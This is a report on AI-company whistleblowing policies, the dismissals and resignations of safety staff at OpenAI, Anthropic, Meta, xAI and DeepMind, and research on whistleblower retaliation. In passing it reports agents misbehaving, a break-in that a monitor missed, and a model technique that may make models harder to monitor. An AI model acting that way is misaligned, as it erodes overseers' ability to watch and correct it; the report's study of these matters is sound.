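OpenAI's 2024 policy routed reports through the company's legal team. Transformer called this a major conflict of interest, because the same lawyers would have to defend OpenAI if a report led to a dispute. The 2026 version puts Compliance in charge of the Integrity Line and of tracking each concern. Staff can also report misconduct to a manager, human resources, the legal team or security.

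When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI first checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to an investigator, who collects documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator then discusses the findings with human resources and agrees the outcome with "the appropriate manager". OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and promises an update within 30 days, except in unusual circumstances.

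For an AI Safety Concern, Compliance consults subject experts and asks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It can then close the matter or take it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. AIWI credits OpenAI with introducing deadlines, but the deadlines appear only in the misconduct procedure. OpenAI promises that Compliance will tell the person who raised a safety concern when the review is over, but gives no date.

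Anthropic sends reports to its Responsible Scaling Officer, a post that the co-founder Jared Kaplan held in December 2025. This officer also interprets the RSP and approves relevant decisions to develop or release models. A report about a release may therefore go to the person who approved it. The July RSP reduces this problem by letting staff choose who receives a report, with options that include at least one executive who does not report to the officer.

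Under the December rules, reports about the officer's own behaviour went to Anthropic's president. In the July RSP, Anthropic promises that at least one recipient will be a board member. This may be a smaller change than it seems, because the president, Daniela Amodei, has also been a director. A promise to include a director from outside management would be stronger.

Anthropic also promises to investigate reports "promptly" and document what it finds, though the RSP doesn't specify a number of days. Since February, employees have been able to ask informally whether something might breach the RSP without triggering an investigation. That suits someone who is unsure and wants a quick answer, but an executive could hear about a real breach this way and have no duty under the policy to look into it.

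### What reaches the board

Anthropic promises its board a quarterly update on all reports of possible breaches, whether or not the investigation confirmed them. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and "may" tell the public.

OpenAI leaves more to its staff, who may notify the board's Audit Committee about serious misconduct and may escalate a safety concern to the Safety and Security Committee. A director would find it hard to notice a pattern in reports that staff had closed one by one. The quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires partly fill this gap, but OpenAI does not mention them in the policy.

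Neither the OpenAI policy nor the RSP includes an appeals process. OpenAI warns that some safety concerns may not be resolved to the employee's "complete satisfaction", and asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether people made it with good intentions, sound reasoning and a proper debate. This advice is sensible for ordinary disagreements but less helpful to someone who thinks the decision-makers have a stake in the outcome.

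### Going outside, and retaliation

OpenAI tells staff that they are always free to report to an outside authority without notifying the company. It names the SEC, Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline, and gives a violation of SB 53 as an example of something to report. This is a change from the contracts that whistleblowers complained about in 2024, which their lawyers said required staff to get the company's consent first.

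Outside authorities do not include journalists or independent evaluators. In the same policy that it uses to invite safety concerns, OpenAI lists "media leaks" as misconduct, so it also asks staff to report colleagues who talk to the press. In the accompanying statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects. The European appendix does explain when the law there may protect someone who goes public.

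Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. OpenAI's policy has no such promise. If Anthropic uses a non-disparagement clause for other purposes, people may disclose that the clause exists. These commitments would rule out the secret agreement that Neel Nanda signed in 2022. They don't release anyone from confidentiality, so a former employee could call Anthropic reckless but might not be free to describe what she saw.

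OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes subtle forms, such as isolating someone or singling them out for negative treatment. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Some exclusion is necessary, since raising a concern shouldn't protect an employee from criticism of poor work forever, but a manager who wanted to punish an employee would probably describe the punishment as performance management.

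These promises may also be unenforceable in court. Most American technology workers are employed "at will", which means the company can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns that an internal policy generally creates no enforceable rights unless it does so explicitly, and that standard terms in employment contracts may cancel even explicit rights. OpenAI does not tell staff which of its promises go beyond what the law requires and may be voluntary.

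Anthropic's December policy treated internal reports about the RSP as legally protected. AIWI asked what the legal basis was. The answer isn't obvious, since Anthropic calls the RSP voluntary, but the company would look bad arguing in court that such reports are unprotected after writing this policy.

### One skipped test, two procedures

Suppose an engineer learns on Monday that her company will launch a model on Friday without a test that its safety rules require. The test measures how much the model helps people make biological weapons. Her manager says that the previous version passed and that the test would take two weeks.

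At OpenAI, a lot depends on how Compliance classifies her report. If it sees possible misconduct, she should get an acknowledgement by Wednesday, and an investigator will start looking into whether anyone broke a law or policy. The manager knew about the rule and skipped the test anyway, so the investigator may well find that someone did. But OpenAI doesn't have to update her for 30 days, and by then customers will have been using the model for almost four weeks.

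If Compliance sees the matter as an AI Safety Concern, it could take it before Friday to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release. This route is more useful to someone who wants to stop the launch. However, senior leaders may already have known that the test was missing and accepted the earlier result. Compliance could then conclude that the right people had made a business decision and close the review. The engineer would hear that the review was over, but nobody would have ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its framework.

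She would do best to report the skipped test as both. Breaking the law is misconduct under the policy, even if unintentional, and SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under the act. If she mentions the statute, Compliance will find it harder to treat her report as a difference of opinion.

At Anthropic, she first has to find the sentence that requires the test. This has become harder because, since October 2024, the RSP has called for an overall case that a model is safe enough instead of a fixed list of tests. In the July version, Anthropic also acknowledges that it cannot specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. If the requirement appears only in the Frontier Compliance Framework, the published reporting policy doesn't cover her concern.

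Suppose the RSP does require the test. If she asks about it informally, she may get a helpful answer, but Anthropic doesn't have to investigate and the launch can go ahead. If she files a formal report, Anthropic has to investigate promptly. She should probably address it to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer, who may have approved the launch. The board will hear about the report in the next quarterly update even if the investigator rejects it. Under OpenAI's policy alone, a rejected report might never reach a director.

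Neither company promises to delay a launch while it looks into a report. For this engineer, that omission matters more than most of the differences between the policies.

### AIWI's assessments

AIWI had reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy with help from academics and employment lawyers, and sent the company 13 recommendations. In January 2026 AIWI judged that the new version wholly or partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. It welcomed the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for AI safety and the deadlines, and called the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer had published. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations, so they may not have caused the changes.

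The assessment also compared the policy with SB 53, which had taken effect less than two weeks before OpenAI published the new version. OpenAI had the basic structure that the act requires, including an anonymous channel and a ban on retaliation. AIWI found no explicit commitment to:

- monthly updates for the person who made the report
- quarterly reports to officers and directors
- a yearly notice telling staff about their rights under the act
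- a separate route for complaints about senior leaders.

OpenAI may do all of these things in practice, and the law applies whether or not the policy repeats it. But an employee who has read only the policy won't know to expect a monthly update, and won't notice if one doesn't come.

AIWI found that OpenAI's policy may be more generous than SB 53 in one respect, because it lets all staff use the anonymous channel, whether or not their job involves assessing catastrophic risk. AIWI took this as a sign that OpenAI regards every employee as a "covered employee" under the act. That seems optimistic, because a company can open its channel to everyone without conceding that everyone may sue under the act, and OpenAI's policy does not concede this.

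The unmet recommendations mostly concern independence. AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is from the legal team and executives, and found no assurance that OpenAI wouldn't use legal privilege to withhold investigation records from an employee who later sued. It also found no sign that OpenAI measures how well the system works. It concluded that well-informed staff might avoid the channel for the most serious reports, such as those about senior leaders or catastrophic risks, and advised anyone with a high-stakes concern to see an independent lawyer first.

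AIWI gave an initial reaction to the December text of Anthropic's policy, not a full evaluation. It welcomed the publication but stressed that the policy was partial, and found its relationship to Anthropic's unpublished policies confusing. It also praised Anthropic for publishing without a scandal or pressure from regulators. The part about regulators is a little generous, since SB 53 was due to take effect two weeks later and would require an anonymous channel, though it didn't require Anthropic to publish anything about the channel.

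AIWI most liked Anthropic's promise to check compliance with the policy through monitoring and internal and external reviews, but it did not know what Anthropic would measure. The July RSP adds a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether Anthropic followed the RSP's main procedures. The RSP covers reporting, so a thorough reviewer could ask to see how the company handled actual reports.

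### The campaign for publication

AIWI launched its campaign in July 2025 at a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill. More than 35 people and organisations signed its call, including former staff of AI companies. AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out three levels of disclosure. At Level 0, a company acknowledges having a policy and may give a contact address. At Level 1, it publishes the policy. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the share of people who left the company after making a report. AIWI asked every company to reach at least Level 1.

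Companies in other industries already publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's examples include the chip-equipment maker ASML, the brewer Heineken, Tata Steel and the bank ABN Amro. It also cites a 2024 study that found 54% of 70 Dutch companies published statistics about whistleblowing cases, usually in the annual report. So even Level 2, which no frontier AI developer had reached when the campaign began, is fairly common in the Netherlands.

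Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that one AI company had sent a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI ran a campaign asking the company's employees about support for internal reporting channels. Koch said AIWI had offered to help the company both before and after the campaign launched. The letter shows that at least one company was prepared to use lawyers against a request to publish a procedure. Koch declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it privately, so the letter can't be held against any particular developer.

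OpenAI and Anthropic also have a mixed record. The Information, a technology news site, reported that both companies had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections on the grounds that they could expose trade secrets, though Anthropic eventually supported SB 53. A company may reasonably object to part of a bill and still run a good internal system, but a voluntary policy has an advantage for the company, which can rewrite it.

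### What the other developers have published

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published no policy on raising concerns, or only fragments of one, when AIWI checked in December 2025. In January, AIWI confirmed that the first three still had not published a full policy, and none of the four is known to have done so since. Transformer asked Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, whether they were willing to publish one, and neither answered.

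AIWI placed all four companies at Level 0, but Alphabet and Meta do have public codes of conduct that forbid retaliation and explain where staff can report violations. These codes apply to the whole company and mostly cover matters such as bribery, harassment and conflicts of interest. They don't specify who would assess a researcher's technical warning about a model, or whether that person could delay a release.

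Outsiders can infer from SB 53 that Google, Meta and, if it is large enough, xAI should have an anonymous channel. The act requires them to inform their staff but not the public. Mistral, as a French company, comes under the European Whistleblower Directive, which requires employers with at least 50 workers to set up an internal channel but not to publish the procedure for using it.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Beijing developer Z.ai have no publicly known whistleblowing policy for AI safety. According to the Future of Life Institute, these three and Mistral had also published no safety framework of their own by June 2026, although they had signed shared commitments. A policy like Anthropic's would therefore do little for their staff, because it covers only breaches of a framework.

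### Whether a published policy proves anything

A company can easily publish a policy and then break it in ways that readers of the policy cannot see. Managers can punish people informally, investigators can lack time or expertise, and staff may never learn that the procedure exists. OpenAI published its first policy after a scandal about its contracts, and Transformer asked how much of it was public relations. OpenAI had the most detailed public policy in the industry by October 2026, when it dismissed three safety researchers. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the dismissals exposed the risks of leaving companies to regulate themselves.

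AIWI largely accepts the objection. It describes policies as "statements – not action" and does not treat publication as evidence that a reporting system is safe to use. But it argues that outsiders can't begin to check a policy they haven't read. Once a policy is published, lawyers can find gaps before those gaps harm an employee, job applicants can compare companies, and an employee who believes her employer broke a promise not to retaliate can point to the text.

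This reply seems right, partly because a published policy is better evidence of a system's weaknesses than of its strengths. Outsiders can't learn much about how OpenAI's managers behave from its promise not to retaliate. But they can see that the policy provides no appeal and sets no deadline for safety concerns, and those gaps exist whatever the managers intend. AIWI goes too far when it suggests that companies which keep their policies private are unlikely to have stronger ones, because a cautious legal department could withhold a good policy as easily as a bad one.

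Only figures on use and outcomes would show whether the procedures work, and even those can be hard to interpret. A company may receive no reports because it has no problems or because its staff are afraid to report them. AIWI therefore asks for several measures together, including the share of people who report anonymously, which may rise when trust falls, and surveys of whether staff understand the system. Anthropic gave METR some information about the use of its channel during an earlier review of the RSP, so it evidently keeps records that it could publish regularly. The yearly figures that California's Attorney General must publish from 2027 won't replace company figures, because they will cover reports to the state, and most people report to their employer first.

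## Dismissals, resignations and leaks

Frontier AI companies publish almost nothing about what happens to staff who raise concerns, so outsiders learn about it mainly from public disputes. A closely watched dispute began on 1 October 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

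Korbak and Balesni worked on monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing, mostly by reading the chain of thought it produces before it answers. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR when OpenAI asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni took part in OpenAI's investigation and was trying to get rival companies to commit to keeping models monitorable. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

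OpenAI first explained that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It did not identify the information or who had received it. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

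The timing looked bad for OpenAI because, in the same week, it alerted more than 100 outside organisations to misbehaviour by its agents and received a subpoena from California's Attorney General about cybersecurity incidents. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers and asked what it was hiding. He was guessing, because nobody outside the dispute yet knew what the three had shared.

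The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered on 8 October with posts on X and a joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Their accounts of their dismissals have little in common.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. According to the letter, OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time.

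Wang wrote that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said she had been given permission to access it to help with recruiting, and had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. By her account, IT did not remove it, and the executive's messages kept appearing in her inbox among her own. She said that when she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes.

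The letter does not state what reason OpenAI gave Balesni, but it defends his contacts with other companies. It says he had discussed the work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. This defense suggests that OpenAI objected to something he shared. Balesni wrote that he believed the company had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

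The three also denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about a technique behind Astra that might make models harder to monitor. They pointed out that the article had undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. This is a fair argument about motive, but a researcher alarmed by the technique might also have had a reason to leak.

OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" going beyond what the researchers had disclosed. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas, and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, but still did not describe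 any violation.

More details came out in late October. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

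Disappearing messages are an ordinary precaution against hackers, though they can look suspicious. Their loss makes the dispute harder to settle, because they might have cleared the researchers or proved OpenAI right. Whether the denial is true also depends on what counts as confidential. METR could hardly have investigated the break-in without learning things the public didn't know, and Korbak was its technical contact. He and OpenAI may agree about much of what he told METR but disagree about whether he had permission to share it.

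It is odd that three people lost their jobs at the same time over an email account, conversations with METR and, apparently, talks with rival companies. Perhaps OpenAI was looking for the source of The Information's article and found other conduct that it considered a breach. That would fit both sides' accounts, but there is no direct evidence for it.

### Where a hired evaluator fits in the rules

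OpenAI's policy on raising concerns protects reports to public authorities and treats unauthorised disclosure to outsiders as misconduct. METR is not a public authority, but OpenAI had invited it in, so it was not an ordinary outsider either. The policy has no rule for this situation, so what an employee may tell METR depends on the terms of METR's engagement and the instructions the employee received, neither of which is public.

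Suppose METR asks an engineer why a monitor missed the break-in, and a full answer requires explaining how OpenAI's servers connect to each other. The agreement covers the monitor but doesn't mention the servers. If she explains both, METR would see this as cooperation, while OpenAI's security team could see it as mishandling sensitive information.

Greenblatt's position is less clear than METR's. OpenAI gave both METR and Redwood access for six days after the break-in, so discussing the incident with him during those days might have been part of the job, but discussing Astra's design with him a month later probably wasn't. OpenAI hasn't published the dates or contents of the chats, which matter more than the app the researchers used.

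American law gives little protection to anyone who shares information with an evaluator. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Nolan, knew of no law that would protect disclosures to an outside safety group and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

The researchers might still have a legal claim based on what they said inside OpenAI. Balesni had discussed the loss of monitorability with directors and executives. If he warned them of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and the warning contributed to his dismissal, SB 53 would require OpenAI to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. No public evidence shows that either condition holds, and none of the three researchers appears to have sued.

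Twenty House Democrats led by Casar wrote to Altman on 29 October with 11 sets of questions, to be answered by 13 November. They asked what each researcher had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. These are the right questions, but the signatories are in the minority party and can't compel OpenAI to answer.

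The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but METR was among the embedded assessors OpenAI announced in November. They also feared the effect on colleagues, which is harder to check. They wrote that conduct "considered normal last month" had become grounds for dismissal and that everyone at OpenAI was now guessing what was allowed. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, it could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing rules for contact with evaluators, as requested in the letter.

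### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the resignations of 2024

OpenAI had a similar dispute two years earlier. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and he says human resources gave him a formal warning for doing so. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024.

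That June, Aschenbrenner said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that OpenAI had accused him of leaking because he sent a brainstorming document on safety to three outside researchers for comment. He believed he had removed everything sensitive, but OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He had also refused to sign the November 2023 staff letter that demanded the board's resignation after it removed Altman. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, warned that this was only one side of the story, but noted that OpenAI had not responded after more than a week. The company later told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

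Even if Aschenbrenner broke a rule, he may have lost his job because of the memo. A company annoyed with someone can look harder for violations, or punish one it would overlook in a colleague. To find out, an investigator would need to know how OpenAI treated other people who shared similar documents, which neither Aschenbrenner nor the public knows. The same comparison would help with Wang's case, since other assistants and recruiters must sometimes open the wrong email.

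The resignations that followed in May 2024 had a larger effect. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike led the superalignment team together and left OpenAI within hours of each other. Explaining his departure on X, Leike accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". He had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for some time, and wanted much more work on security, monitoring and preparation for the next models. Sutskever left on publicly friendly terms.

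OpenAI disbanded their team and spread its work across the company. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that OpenAI's leaders responded that they might delay releases to meet their safety standards. On 28 May the company announced a Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Altman was a member, so he would help assess criticisms of his own leadership. He left the committee that September. It still exists, and the researchers dismissed in 2026 addressed their letter to it.

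Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) in August that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for such systems, left in October because he wanted to work with fewer constraints, according to Fortune (2024). He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for human-level AI, and added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this.

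### OpenAI staff who spoke up in 2025 and early 2026

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised the company in October 2025 without resigning. Encode, a three-person nonprofit that had worked on SB 53, had accused OpenAI of using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. Achiam wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great". Fortune (2025) reported that he called his post "possibly a risk to my whole career".

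He kept his job at the time. About four months later, OpenAI disbanded his team, moved its seven members elsewhere and made him "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. There is no evidence that his post caused this, but the disbanding fits a pattern Platformer described in 2024, in which executives lose interest in a safety team, idealistic members protest, and the company dissolves the team and says its work is everyone's responsibility. Gizmodo compared leading safety work at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional band that keeps losing its drummers.

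KFGO counted warnings from three OpenAI employees in one week of February 2026. The researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned after two years and explained in The New York Times that advertising in ChatGPT created "a potential for manipulating users". An engineer posted that he finally felt the existential threat from AI. The third was Ryan Beiermeister, a senior executive who worked on safety policy. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired her after she opposed a plan to allow erotic content in ChatGPT.

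OpenAI said it had dismissed Beiermeister for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Only someone who has seen the investigation can judge who is right. Her earlier opposition to the plan is weak evidence of retaliation, because senior safety staff oppose many plans, and almost any of them who was dismissed would have objected to something beforehand.

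### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

DeepMind's best-known disputes have involved groups of staff objecting to military work. In May 2024 about 200 employees, a sizeable minority, signed an internal letter asking the company to stop armed forces from using its technology. Time magazine reported this in August, when signatories said they had received no meaningful answer. Google nonetheless dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join a union, partly because of that decision.

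The most informative case at Meta was a leaked document. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which ran to more than 200 pages and permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, so readers could judge the text itself instead of relying on the source's word. Meta said the examples allowing such conversations were mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

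Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Meta's team had "fudged" the test results for its Llama 4 model "a little bit" by using different versions of the model for different tests. Meta had denied a separate accusation, that it trained the model on test questions. LeCun had fallen out with Meta's leaders over strategy and was starting a rival company. But outsiders had already noticed in April 2025 that the version Meta submitted to one popular leaderboard was not the one it released, which makes his account easier to believe.

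Two co-founders of xAI, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left in February 2026 with friendly public messages. Tech Brew (2026) noted that Musk made it sound as if he had pushed them out. Neither version indicates whether Wu and Ba had concerns about safety.

Devin Kim, an early xAI employee who worked on the later stages of training Grok, sued xAI and its parent SpaceX in Santa Clara County on 9 June 2026. He says he repeatedly warned managers that the chatbot lacked safeguards against discrimination, misinformation and help with weapons. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he says xAI dismissed him in September 2025, before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety. He says the dismissal cost him equity, and he wants compensation, punitive damages and a declaration that the companies acted unlawfully.

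A court has yet to test Kim's allegations. The scheduled presentation should be easy to check, because there ought to be a calendar entry and slides. It will be harder to establish why xAI dismissed him. The law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw, in *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, suggests that California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, covers threats to public safety as well as breaches of law. That seems too broad, since the section requires a suspected breach of a law or regulation. Kim will probably need to connect his warnings to particular laws, and SB 53 can't help him because it took effect after he left.

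### Anthropic's departures, and the staff who spoke to Axios

Two researchers have left Anthropic with public warnings. One of them, Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards, published a resignation letter in February 2026 saying that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, including AI. He said he had seen, at work and elsewhere, how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions, but he did not accuse the company of breaking a rule.

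Jacob Coxon's departure in September 2026 was more pointed, because he said that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". A charge this general is hard for Anthropic to rebut or for outsiders to verify. Some people still at the company, such as Evan Hubinger, were saying similar things. Coxon's decision to leave gave his warning some force, because it suggests that he meant it. The warning also reached Congress unexpectedly, through Senator Moreno's complaint that Anthropic was too alarmist, although Coxon objected to the risks the companies were taking.

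The Axios report by Madison Mills on 24 November suggests that people who stay at the companies share these worries. Her sources said that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

More than two dozen sources is a lot for a report of this kind, and one disgruntled person is very unlikely to have made the story up. Still, the two companies employ thousands of people, and those who feel calm have less reason to talk to a reporter. The report therefore supports the claim that some insiders are seriously afraid, but not any estimate of how many. Sources may also exaggerate how powerful the models are, because they are proud of them or own shares.

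Neither company contradicted the central claim when it replied to Axios. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also confirms that at least one strong model had failed its standards. However, OpenAI released a later version of Astra in November, as one would expect if the problems were fixable.

### What each way of objecting achieved

Quiet resignations had the least visible effect outside the company. About half of OpenAI's specialists in the safety of human-level AI left, most of them with little explanation, and the public learned the number only because Kokotajlo counted. An employee may have good reasons to leave quietly, such as protecting former colleagues or keeping the chance to collaborate with the company. But the company then loses a sceptic without anyone else being warned.

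Public departures attracted attention but only sometimes led to change. Leike's had the clearest result, since OpenAI announced a new safety committee less than two weeks later. OpenAI might have created the committee anyway, because it announced at the same time that it had begun training its next model. Hitzig's essay did not stop the advertising. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement had more effect, leading to the publication of the contracts and then to their withdrawal.

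Internal protest has rarely worked in the cases that are publicly known. According to the House Democrats' letter, which relies on The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, it is the most serious item in the dispute, because the warning was specific, went to the right people and came true. OpenAI did not mention the warning in its 31 August reply to Casar's first letter about the break-in.

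Larger groups may have more influence. The dismissed researchers say that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", and Altman later supported the idea of pacing. But he was also responding to the break-in, Amodei and regulators, so it is unclear how much the petition influenced him.

Leaked documents produced the quickest changes. OpenAI withdrew its exit terms within a week of the first Vox story, and Meta removed the passages about children as soon as Reuters asked about them. In both cases, readers could check the wording, the company could not plausibly deny it, and the problem was easy to fix. A leak about a model's design, by contrast, may help competitors and can put innocent colleagues under suspicion. The three dismissed researchers say that the leak about Astra also set back their attempt to agree on limits.

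Former staff have also had some success appealing to officials with the power to act. In April 2025 a group of them opposed OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit parent's control. They filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit through the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, and several signed an open letter asking state attorneys general to intervene, as Fortune reported. In May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The 2024 complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts led to no known penalty, but AIWI credits it with influencing SB 53 and the federal whistleblower bill.

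These comparisons suggest that an objection works best when it comes with a document or reaches someone who can order a change. The sample is small, though, and the people who chose each route differed in seniority, knowledge and goals.

### Why cases are poor evidence about a whole company

An employer often has good reasons not to explain a dismissal. A detailed explanation could identify a colleague who complained, reveal the information the company is trying to protect, or give the former employee grounds to sue for defamation. OpenAI's vagueness about the three researchers is therefore consistent with either a strong case or a weak one. Former employees are freer to talk, but they choose what to include and may never have seen the evidence against them. Readers usually get a detailed story from the former employee and a short denial from the company, and the detailed story seems more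 convincing.

Public disputes alone don't show whether a company mostly listens to its staff or mostly frightens them into silence, because the concerns it resolves rarely become news. Suppose staff raise 100 serious concerns in a year, managers fix 90 of them, and five of the remaining ten lead to a public row. A newspaper reader would see only the five failures. The reader would see the same five if managers had fixed only ten concerns and the other 85 people had kept quiet out of fear.

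The number of public disputes is a poor basis for ranking the companies. OpenAI has had by far the most, and some of that surely reflects how it has treated people. But reporters also watch it more closely than its rivals, and since 2024 it has released most former staff from their promises not to criticise it, so more of them are free to speak.

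## What studies of whistleblowing show

Researchers studying whistleblowing in other industries have looked to lawsuits, hotline records and calls to an advice line for better evidence than public disputes provide. Little of this research covers AI companies.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Ethan Beri of Oxford University and Mauricio Baker of the research institute RAND wrote *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* to help governments design a reporting programme for AI. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common. For each case, Beri spent 90 minutes to three hours on interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in up to 58 fields.

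Many results are ranges because the sources are incomplete. At least 17 of the 30 people suffered retaliation and three cases were unclear, so the rate is between 57% and 67%. Harassment was the most common form (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%). Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half the people and helped the careers of at least 17%.

Half of the 30 whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one outside it. Only four (13%) sought anonymity, and all four got it, though two were later exposed. At least 87% seemed to have moral motives, and at least a third seemed to have a grudge.

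An engineer at an AI company can't use these figures to estimate her own risk of retaliation because, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, their sample contains only famous cases in which the report had some success. Suppose 1,000 people report concerns and their employers punish 100 of them, a rate of 10%. Punishment makes a better news story, so 12 of those 100 become famous, compared with 9 of the 900 who weren't punished. A researcher who studies only the 21 famous whistleblowers will find that 12 of them, or 57%, suffered retaliation.

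The true rate could also be higher than the sample suggests, because lists of notable whistleblowers leave out people whom a company quietly dismissed before anyone listened to them. Even a random sample with 17 victims out of 30 would be too small to give a precise estimate, since it would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 40% to over 70%.

The focus on famous cases may also distort the finding about motives. Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case to allow for people flattering themselves, but those who compile lists of famous cases may favor people they admire. The low figure for anonymity is almost certainly misleading, because anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous.

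### Who exposes fraud, and whether money helps

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) sampled frauds rather than whistleblowers. They collected shareholder lawsuits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, removed the weak ones, and kept 216 cases of alleged fraud from 1996 to 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the alleged fraud. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive the press called the whistleblower.

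Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Their true share may be higher, because some may have secretly tipped off journalists or regulators who got the credit. Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. That figure covers a few dozen people at most and relies on their own accounts, but it makes it harder to attribute the retaliation in Beri and Baker's sample to fame alone.

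Money seems to encourage employees to expose fraud. In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care companies often bill the government, and under the False Claims Act a person who reveals fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Those in the sample who won such cases received $46.7 million on average. The gap between health care and other industries remained after Dyck and colleagues adjusted for other differences between them. However, nurses and doctors may also have professional reasons to speak up that such adjustments miss.

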